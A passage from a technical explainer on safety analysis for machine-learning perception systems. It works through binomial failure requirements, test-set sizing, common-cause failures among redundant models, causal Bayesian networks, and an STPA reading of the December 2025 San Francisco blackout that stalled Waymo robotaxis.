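Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose that the images are independent. The probability that it misses the sign in the first seven images and detects it in the last five is p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵. Seven misses can fall among twelve images in 792 different ways, all with this same probability. Adding the matching terms for eight to twelve misses gives the binomial formula

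P(missing alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. (Two of Pai's equations print the last exponent as n − 1, a misprint for n − i.)

For p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image and treats 0.124 as the limit. Under these assumptions, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten meets the target of at most one failed alert in 5,000 approaches.

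The threshold of six is a design choice. The upper limit on p would be about 0.17 if the rule required five detections and about 0.08 if it required seven. (Pai reads slightly higher limits from a graph.) Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and allowed p to reach 0.19. The binomial formula gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the target.

A lower threshold makes missing alerts rarer, but it also takes fewer false detections to cause a false alert. Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

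Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses in a group of twelve images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows two misses but not three. The limit is stricter than it looks, because a network with p = 0.1 would break it in about 11% of approaches, although the rule would still confirm the sign in nearly all of them.

### How many images to test

Nobody knows the true value of p. The team can measure only the share of misses in a test set, which must be large enough for that share to be close to the true value. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for η independent images guarantees that

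P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2ηε²).

Pai sets the right-hand side to 10⁻³, in proportion to the safety target, and ε to half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012. Solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288,

or 26,393 images after rounding up. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, the true rate is very unlikely to be above 11.2%, which is still below the limit.

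The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it requires more images than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10%. But the images must be independent, and successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so 26,393 independent images would require about as many separate approaches. Those approaches must also represent the airports, weather and light in which the system will operate.

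### Can a fixed network have a failure probability?

The errors of Pai's network are systematic, which is the kind of failure for which Khlaaf rejects failure rates. Pai agrees that they are systematic but replies that the images arrive with certain frequencies. The network's failure probability is the total frequency of the images that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

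Suppose snow half covers the sign in one approach out of 500, and the network always misses such signs. This adds 1/500 to the network's failure probability, although nothing in the network is random.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's reliability in the same way and calls the frequencies of its inputs the operational profile. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, the average error probability across all regions of the input space was 0.0030. Weighting each region by how often its inputs occurred raised the figure to 0.0049, because the errors lay where inputs were most common.

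The reply justifies assigning a probability to the basic event, but that probability depends on the mix of inputs, as Burton's failure rate does. The same network could meet Pai's requirement at a dry airport and fail to meet it at a rainy one. Pai accepts that the probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, and asks for a carefully described operational design domain.

The network's average failure rate can also mislead in a way that a hardware failure rate usually does not. Nobody can tell which of a thousand identical relays will fail next, so the average is a reasonable guide for each of them. But if the network cannot recognise a particular sign, every aircraft that approaches it in similar conditions goes without an alert. Crews based at the airport with that sign face a much higher risk than the average.

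Besides relying on input frequencies, the binomial formula treats twelve images of the same sign as independent, which Pai concedes they are not. Pai uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic image sequences. They could do so by counting missing alerts. About 15,000 separate approaches without a missing alert would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, regardless of how the misses are distributed among the twelve images. Because this tests the target directly, a team that can run it has less need of the per-image figure as evidence of safety. The figure is still useful earlier, when the team is training the network and has no complete system to test.

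### A monitor that trades missed hazards for false alarms

False alarms, which Pai leaves for later work, are half of the analysis in Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. Their system has an object detector and an out-of-distribution detector, a second network that flags images unlike the training data. The vehicle brakes if either gives a positive result. Yuhas and Easwaran define two top events and find the causes of each:

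- No braking despite a hazard: the object detector misses the hazard or answers too late, AND the monitor gives no alarm or answers too late.
- Braking without a hazard: the object detector reports a false object, OR the monitor gives an alarm.

The monitor adds an input to an AND gate in the first tree and to an OR gate in the second. If timing is not a problem, the monitor can only reduce missed hazards and only increase false alarms. To compare the two effects, Yuhas and Easwaran multiply the probability of each top event by its severity and add the products.

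Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a hazard. The object detector misses 5% of hazards and reports a false object in 0.1% of clear images. A monitor that flags 60% of the missed hazards and 1% of the clear images would cut missed hazards from 50 to 20 per million images but raise false alarms from about 1,000 to 11,000. The monitor would lower the total risk only if a missed hazard is more than about 330 times as severe as a false alarm.

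The monitor and the object detector share a processor, so a larger monitor may be more accurate but can make the detector's output arrive too late. Yuhas and Easwaran searched for designs that minimise the total risk without using more processor time on average than the original system, and reduced the risk by up to 42.3%.

Their calculation assumes that, when both networks finish on time, the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm whether the object detector is right or wrong. This assumption may understate the benefit of a good monitor, which should raise most of its alarms on images the object detector gets wrong.

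### Where the targets come from

Pai could start from a limit in aviation guidance. In other fields, the connection between a system's target and its model's accuracy is often missing. Salay and colleagues found an example in a published template for safety arguments. It includes one claim that a vehicle will have at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

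Dong and colleagues use HAZOP to find the top events and fault trees to divide the permitted risk among the components. Their case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as pipelines and wind-farm cables. They apply HAZOP guide words to the data that pass between the vehicle's programs. For example, when they apply "wrong value" to the link from the object detector to the path planner, they identify misclassification as a cause and a collision or an unsafe distance as possible consequences.

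A HAZOP table is hard to convert directly into a fault tree because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out the chain of events between each cause and its consequence. Each chain becomes one path through the fault tree, in this case under the top event "loss of a safe distance to assets".

Analysts choose a limit for the top event, then try different probabilities for the basic events until they find a practical combination that meets it. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in one mission out of 1,000, and hardware failures account for 4 × 10⁻⁴ of that, leaving 6 × 10⁻⁴ for misclassification. If a separate acoustic guidance system corrects 95% of dangerous misclassifications in time, the classifier can make a dangerous misclassification in up to 1.2% of missions. Without the acoustic system, the limit is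 0.06%. A team whose classifier falls short can retrain it or improve another part of the vehicle.

Dong and colleagues suggest basing the limit at the top of the tree on the performance record of human divers and remote operators who do the same work, but warn that this record may contain too little data.

Road accidents have better statistics. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour based on accidents on German motorways. They relate it to perception errors through a product like the one for the van and the deer:

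harm per hour = errors per hour × P(the situation makes the error dangerous) × P(nobody can avoid the accident) × P(the harm is severe enough to count)

If the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and missed objects are allowed to account for the whole benchmark, the perception system is allowed to miss one object about every 3,300 hours. This result depends on the probabilities being accurate. If a miss is dangerous in 10% of situations rather than the assumed 1%, the permitted error rate is ten times too high. Yu and colleagues estimate this share from simulations and recorded traffic on congested Chinese motorways. For errors in an object's position, they limit the size rather than the rate, because a small error may never cause a serious collision.

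A fault tree can also reduce the testing needed to show that a system meets its target. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to break a target down, gives the example of three sensors that make a car brake if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. To allow for the uncertainty in such small counts, the paper puts their miss probabilities at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, a 2-of-3 gate then gives the whole system a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Tests of the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

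### From a requirement to the missing data

Suppose Pai's network misses the sign in 15% of its test images. The team knows from the fault tree that this rate is too high and can calculate from the binomial formula how far it has to fall. But the tree stops at the basic event, so it doesn't show whether the training set lacked snow-covered signs, had badly placed labels or came from a different camera, and the team can't use it to decide which images to collect.

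The team can narrow the search by splitting the basic event. Salay and colleagues divide the limit on crashes first among patterns of misperception and then among the conditions that affect perception, giving each condition its own permitted error rate. In the van's cause tree, a similar split linked 76% of the missed deer to poor light. The training set may have too few dusk pictures, or the camera may be too noisy in low light for the model to make out a deer. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have to examine the dataset or retrain the model with more dusk pictures.

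Splitting the event does not help if the test data have the same gap as the training data. Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile from existing data and mention the training set as one possible source. If the van's training set contains no deer, an estimate based on it will give deer little or no weight. The basic event then gets a low probability because of the same gap that makes the van dangerous. The team could catch this by comparing the profile with a source independent of the van's cameras, such as records of animal collisions on its routes.

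## When failures share a cause: dependence and Bayesian networks

A fault tree can give the wrong answer even if its probability for every basic event is correct. As Jahanian explains, multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the events are independent.

Dependence matters most where a design relies on redundancy. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities never underestimates the total, even if the events are dependent. At an AND gate, multiplying them as if the events were independent can greatly underestimate the probability of failure, as it did for the van's two power supplies.

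Two power supplies that wear out separately fail almost independently, but a gap in the training data affects every image that shows the missing condition. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes misses that persist from frame to frame mainly to hidden features of the object and its surroundings. The same gap in the data can also affect a second model trained on similar data.

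### The braking example with a gap in the data

Pai's system for taxiing aircraft fails to confirm a No Entry sign if its network misses the sign in at least seven of twelve images. If each image has a 0.1 probability of a miss, independent of the other images, this happens in about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Now suppose that 1% of signs appear in a condition absent from the training data, such as a coating of frost, and that the network misses these in 90% of images. Setting the miss probability for all other signs to 0.0919 keeps the average at 0.1. (These numbers are illustrative, and the images are still independent within each group.)

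| Signs | Share of approaches | Misses per image | Sign not confirmed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 0.0919 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Frosted | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9995 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| All | 100% | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

The probability of failure is now about 1.0 × 10⁻², fifty times the target. The average recall, the share of sign images in which the network finds the sign, is still 90%, so the network passes Pai's recall requirement. If the test set has no frosted signs either, the measured miss rate is 9.19%, slightly below the true rate of 10%.

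The dependence is hard to see in pairs of images. After one miss, the chance of missing the next image is 16%, not much above the average of 10%. After six misses it is 90%, because by then the sign is almost certainly frosted. Loosening the confirmation rule does not solve the problem. If one detection in twelve images were enough, the system would still fail to confirm 28% of frosted signs, and the total would be fourteen times the target.

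At an average miss rate of 0.1, the twelve images in an approach contain 1.2 misses on average, so at most 1.2/7 of approaches, or about 17%, can have seven or more misses. Any failure probability from zero up to that limit is compatible with the same recall.

Pai justifies using the independence assumption to set requirements by arguing that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. Requirements derived from random behaviour meet the target by construction, so Pai regards them as the minimum a network must achieve.

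The frosted signs show that the per-image requirement is not enough by itself, since a network can meet it and still fall short of the target by a factor of fifty. Pai's limit on the share of misses in each group of twelve would not expose the problem either, because the network with the data gap exceeds that limit in about 10% of approaches, compared with 11% for a network with independent misses. But Pai also directly limits unconfirmed signs, and this network would clearly fail that requirement. Pai also does not allow verification to assume that misses are independent.

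Engineers can also check each condition separately. If the test set in Pai's calculation were representative, about 264 of its 26,393 images would show frosted signs, and counting the misses among those images separately would reveal the 90% miss rate. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies a similar check to a lidar detector, testing whether a performance target that holds in one triggering condition also holds in others. If there is too little data to decide, the suggested measures include recording more independent examples and asking for a different allocation of the target at vehicle level. Like the coverage check on the van's dataset, checking conditions separately works only for conditions on the team's list.

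### Redundant models that fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem long before machine learning. Some had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee explained why they often do not: as *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes their model, different teams tend to find the same inputs difficult. If θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, then for two versions developed separately

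P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose two teams build obstacle detectors for the van, and each detector misses 1% of obstacles. If the detectors failed independently, one obstacle in 10,000 would get past both. But if deer make up 1% of obstacles, and both detectors miss every deer and nothing else, one in 100 gets past both, so the second detector adds no protection.

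Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficult inputs. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions can fail together less often than independent versions would. For instance, a detector trained without images of deer and another trained without images of cyclists might never miss the same obstacle. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to neural networks.

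*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that their failures were not independent. Two replications with AI coding agents in 2026 also found substantial common failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that diversity may still bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than if failures were independent.

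Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much the errors of trained object detectors overlap in a driving simulator. They counted missed, false and misclassified objects, and looked for errors common to all the detectors in a group, because no voting rule can correct those. Two versions of the YOLO detector, v5n and v8n, shared errors on about 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two detectors with different designs, FCOS and SSD. If the errors had been independent, with the same overall rates, each pair would have shared errors on about 4% of objects.

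They also compared two ways of adding redundancy to a single detector that made errors on 19.4% of objects. Giving the same model pictures from four more cameras reduced the shared errors to 9.7%, while adding four different models reduced them to 4.4%. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it does not show how much of the overlap came from gaps in that data.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same data. On a public set of small photographs, two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. Models that share a dataset therefore do not necessarily make the same mistakes. However, the models were small and trained on only 2,000 pictures, and the data included every class they had to recognise. If a class is missing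 from the shared data, a model of any architecture has no examples of it to learn from.

Models can also share data indirectly if they are adapted from the same foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data. Li and colleagues found that the choice of foundation model affected error rates on different tasks in similar ways. This is weaker evidence of common failure because they compared average error rates rather than errors on the same input.

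A majority vote among language models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. More capable models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve.

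Using different types of sensors offers better protection, because sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect radar. Even so, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes failures that disrupt how their data are combined. A calibration fault can shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor appears to work normally. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives preliminary evidence that neural networks may make dependent errors even when they use different sources of data, though that evidence does not extend directly to camera, lidar and radar.

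Another option is a backup that does not learn from data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a learned detector with a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a minimum height, which increases with distance. Gaps in the training pictures cannot affect this algorithm. It detects obstacles without identifying them, which is enough to make the van brake for a deer.

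### Common-cause events in a fault tree

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) divides a common-cause failure into the cause and a coupling factor that lets it affect several components. For the power supplies, the cause could be water and the coupling factor a shared, unsealed box. For two detectors, the cause could be a lack of deer pictures and the coupling factor the drives that supplied both training sets. The team can remove the cause by adding deer pictures, or the coupling factor by training the second detector on data from elsewhere.

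If analysts know the shared cause, they can draw it as a basic event in each affected branch, as with the fuse that fed both of the van's supplies. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool that lets analysts define a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and the faults it triggers, then generates fault trees that include that cause.

Analysts often expect shared causes but cannot name them all. They can then use the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a single event that disables the whole group. As PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* explains, each basic event in the fault tree is replaced by an OR gate whose inputs are the component's own failure and the common-cause event.

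Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at one tenth. With β = 0.1, the van's supplies, which each fail with probability 10⁻³, have a common-cause event of 10⁻⁴ and independent failures of 9 × 10⁻⁴ each. The probability of losing both is

10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

about a hundred times the result for independent supplies. A third supply of the same type would reduce only the second term. No amount of redundancy can bring the total below 10⁻⁴, which is Jones's main point.

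β is hard to choose. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about the share due to common causes. The hardware figure of one tenth is a poor guide for trained models. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, FCOS and SSD shared about a third of their errors, and the two YOLO versions shared about three quarters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that engineers must measure independence on the actual pair. Even a measured β is an average over conditions. For two detectors that both miss deer, it could be small in the city and close to 1 in a forest.

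A third repair is to calculate the tree separately for each state of the shared cause, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of its state. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes this method for subsystems that share components. Once the analyst fixes the state of every shared component, the remaining failures are independent. The table of familiar and frosted signs was calculated this way. The result is exact if the list of shared causes is complete, but ten shared causes with two states each would require 1,024 calculations.

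### Seeing a bright picture and making one

A Bayesian network represents such combinations in one graph. Each node is a variable, with arrows leading to it from the variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of those other variables' states. In a *causal* Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects.

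In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) propose causal Bayesian networks as an alternative to fault trees. In these networks, nodes can depend on one another and can have more than two states, such as sun, rain and snow. A cause can also raise the probability of its effect without always producing it.

In their first example, weather affects both the brightness of an object and a camera system's ability to detect it, and brightness also affects detection. The probability of any combination is

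P(weather, brightness, miss) = P(weather) × P(brightness | weather) × P(miss | brightness, weather).

Suppose an engineer wants to add software that adjusts the brightness of pictures before the detector receives them. The engineer needs to know how often the detector would miss objects if the software *made* the pictures bright. A correlation only measures how often it misses objects in pictures that happen to be bright. Judea Pearl's notation for making the pictures bright is do(bright). In the graph, this intervention removes the arrows that lead into brightness, because the weather no longer determines it.

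The two calculations weight the weather differently:

P(miss | bright) = Σ P(weather | bright) × P(miss | bright, weather)

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | bright, weather)

Gansch and colleagues' probability tables give these results:

| Brightness | Missed detections when it occurs naturally | Missed detections if every picture had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
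| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

High brightness has the best result in the middle column and the worst in the right-hand one because 82.5% of the naturally bright cases occur in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. In rain, for example, the detector misses 8% of objects at high brightness and 7% at medium.

Without any adjustment, the detector misses 5.5% of objects. An engineer who followed the correlation would brighten the pictures, which would raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Following the intervention analysis would instead mean shifting them towards medium brightness, which would lower the rate to 5.39%. The difference between the two results is small, at 27 misses per 10,000 objects. These figures hold only if software brightening affects the detector in the same way as natural light, which a team would have to test.

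### The same system as a fault tree and as a network

The second example has two sensors that can each detect an object. In the fault tree, a small or largely hidden object activates a weakness in sensor 1, while dense traffic and a distant object together activate one in sensor 2. The system misses the object only if both sensors do. Assuming the basic events are independent, Gansch and colleagues calculate miss probabilities of 0.014 for sensor 1 and 0.0084 for sensor 2, so the top event has a probability of about 1.18 × 10⁻⁴.

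They then rank the triggering conditions by Birnbaum importance, which measures how strongly the top event's probability responds to a change in a basic event's probability. For independent events it is

P(top event | condition present) − P(top event | condition absent).

In the fault tree, occlusion, where something largely hides the object, has an importance of 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ and ranks third of the four conditions, behind distance and size. In the causal network, its importance is 4.39 × 10⁻⁴ and it ranks first.

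The network includes an arrow from traffic density to occlusion, because vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. Dense traffic therefore makes it harder for sensor 1 to detect the object and weakens sensor 2 at the same time. The fault tree treats traffic and occlusion as independent, so it cannot represent this shared cause. But Gansch and colleagues also replaced the exact AND and OR gates with slightly imperfect ones, so the two models differ in more than their dependencies.

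Preventing occlusion would help less than the higher importance implies. The miss rate among unobstructed objects is lower than the overall rate by a factor of 2.49, but these objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic. If engineers could remove occlusion without changing anything else, the overall miss rate would fall by a factor of only 1.97.

The network can also separate the routes by which a cause acts. Dense traffic multiplies the system's miss probability by 9.64 compared with light traffic. The factor would be 1.19 if traffic acted only through occlusion and sensor 1, and 8.13 if it acted only through sensor 2. An engineer who wants to reduce the effect of traffic should therefore start with sensor 2.

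All these figures come from constructed data. Gansch and colleagues designed the example to resemble a real perception system and leave validation on real data to future work. The example shows that dependence can change a ranking, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What a causal network requires

Data alone often cannot determine where the arrows in the graph should go. A correlation between brightness and missed detections fits an arrow in either direction, even though changing the detector's output does not alter the light. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and to estimate the probabilities from data, because experts' numerical judgements are prone to bias.

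The tables can require a lot of data. In the brightness example, detection depends on three levels of brightness and three kinds of weather, which makes nine combinations. Six causes with three states each would make 729. At 100 examples per combination, the team would need at least 72,900 examples, and the rare combinations that matter most for safety would be the hardest to collect. Teams can merge states to save data, but a merged category such as "bad weather" may hide the one condition in which the detector fails.

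The calculations leave out any cause that the experts omit from the graph. If they had left weather out of the brightness example, the network would have treated the correlation as the effect of an intervention, predicted a miss rate of 4.8% for bright pictures, and led the engineer to make the harmful adjustment. Statistical tests on recorded data can suggest missing causes, as Adee's tests did for traffic density, but only if the recordings contain the condition.

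Once the team suspects a data shortfall, it can add the shortfall as a node with arrows to every model trained on the same drives. Test results from the existing models fill in only half of the probability table, because all of them were trained without deer pictures. To fill in the other half, the team has to train models with deer pictures and compare the results.

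## Hazards without a failed component: system-theoretic analysis

Fault trees, FMEAs and causal networks all trace harm to something that went wrong in a component. But harm can also occur when every component meets its specification, because of how the components interact, how people use them, or what the specification leaves out. Analysts who list only faults and wrong outputs tend to miss these hazards. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding them.

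### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use trained models to interpret the road, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars stopped in traffic while they waited.

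The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area and made 1,593 prolonged stops, while Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in all. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's account is consistent with this, although the company declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

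This can happen while every car and every assistant is working as intended. Suppose, for illustration, that 32 assistants are on duty, each request takes one minute, and each car drives for 20 minutes between requests. With 400 cars, the assistants receive 20 requests a minute and hardly any car waits. With 800 cars, they receive 40 a minute but can answer only 32. The queue grows until 160 cars are standing still, with each stop lasting five minutes. It then stops growing because the 640 cars still moving send only 32 requests a minute.

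An FMEA of the car would probably list asking for confirmation as a control, not as a failure mode. An analyst might add a row for a late reply, but would assume that everything else is normal, so the effect listed would be one car waiting at one junction. An analyst could include the overload in a fault tree as a shared cause, but only after thinking of both the blocked ambulance and the overload.

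### STPA step by step

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from an accident model she proposed in the early 2000s. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control, which can have causes other than component failure. The following analysis of the blackout is illustrative and would have been much harder to do before the event.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. Here these include death or injury, even to someone waiting for an ambulance, and the loss of usable streets. They then identify hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses, such as a stationary car blocking an emergency route. They also draw a boundary around what they can control. Waymo's boundary would include the cars, the assistants and the operations team, but not the power grid.

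Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process. A controller sends control actions to the process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a control algorithm (its way of deciding) and a process model (its picture of the current situation).

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | One car | Proceed, wait, pull over | Sensor data, assistants' answers |
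| Remote assistant | The software's choice at a junction | Confirm or correct | The car's question and pictures |
| Operations team | The fleet and the number of assistants | Add assistants, suspend service | Length of the queue, outage reports, calls from the city |

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For "suspend service", they might find these:

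| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Service continues while waiting cars block the streets |
| Provided | Every car stops at once, some of them in junctions |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Service stops only after traffic has seized up |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Service resumes while most signals are still dark |

A full entry names the controller, the action, the type, the context and the hazard. For example, the operations team suspends service too late when requests exceed the assistants' capacity, so stationary cars block an emergency route. Waymo suspended service shortly before 6 p.m. Koopman thought it should have stopped as soon as the cars began having trouble, while Waymo said it had wanted passengers to finish their trips.

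**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might occur. For human controllers, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists poor feedback, an inaccurate mental model, and errors in outside information such as procedures. All three may have contributed to unsafe actions during the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's managers may have expected the queue to stay manageable, as it had in smaller outages. The electricity company also estimated that power would return sooner than it did.

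The cars had a similar problem because they lacked information about the wider outage. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

Each scenario leads to a safety requirement, for example that cars must receive news of a regional outage. Waymo has since made this change. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark traffic lights now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

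That shortens the queue but removes a check, so the analysts would have to repeat the analysis for a car that misjudges a junction and no longer asks. The check can also fail. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

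### How a data shortfall appears in STPA

In the van, the planning program is a controller, and its process model includes the list of obstacles it receives from the detector. If the detector leaves a deer off that list because its training set lacked deer, an STPA analyst would record an incorrect process model.

The same shortfall appears in a second control loop. The data team controls the dataset by requesting and labelling pictures, and it needs feedback from the road to learn what is missing. If a driver brakes for a deer that the van missed and nobody reports it, the team has no reason to request deer pictures. A reporting channel would provide this feedback and could also reveal other gaps in the dataset.

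Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and found that such breaks between teams are common. Developers of text-to-image models, for example, often use datasets that another group collected, with no way to send feedback to that group. The paper also covers a Dutch model, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Even if the model passed an accuracy or fairness audit, a doctor who trusted an imperfect alert too much could still misdiagnose the baby.

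An analyst can look for the origin of a harmful misdiagnosis in three places. A condition may be missing from the training data because the data and model teams did not share information. The model may be poorly trained, which counts as an inadequate control algorithm. The doctor may misunderstand the alert, which is an incorrect process model. Several of these causes can combine. If hospital rules require doctors to follow the alert, the model becomes a controller rather than an adviser, so the analyst has to base the diagram on how people actually use the system.

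A human team's understanding of the world can also rest on too little data. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo adjusts its number of remote assistants using a detailed analysis of demand. If that analysis relied on earlier, smaller outages, it had the same kind of gap as a training set without deer.

Like a parts FMEA, STPA is less useful inside the model. *RL-STPA* (2026) observes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need to be reinterpreted for a control policy learned by a neural network. The network's weights may not separate how it represents the situation from how it decides what to do. STPA can lead a team to ask whether the detector could misrepresent the road, but only tests can show that it misses deer.

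### What practitioners thought of the two methods

There is little evidence on how AI developers respond to these methods. In the 2022 study that set out FMEA's seven steps, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for about ten minutes.

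The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. They valued FMEA's ordered steps, which some already followed loosely. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and that it places the model among other systems and decisions. One researcher said STPA helped reveal "multiple points of intervention".

They worried that FMEA gives no systematic way to consider how people use a model, and that a large model's functions are hard to separate. Some also found severity and likelihood hard to estimate for social harms. With STPA, they worried that control loops would oversimplify social relationships, and they did not know where to draw the boundary for something like ecological harm. STPA was also less familiar, and they wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it. For both methods, they questioned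 how to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use, and whether companies that reward fast launches would allow the time. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large companies in North America. The impressions are better evidence of what would hinder adoption than of how well either method finds hazards.

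Some of the same researchers then tried both methods on one product, a text-to-image tool for artists. *Beyond the ML Model* reports the following counts.

| Part of the product's life | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

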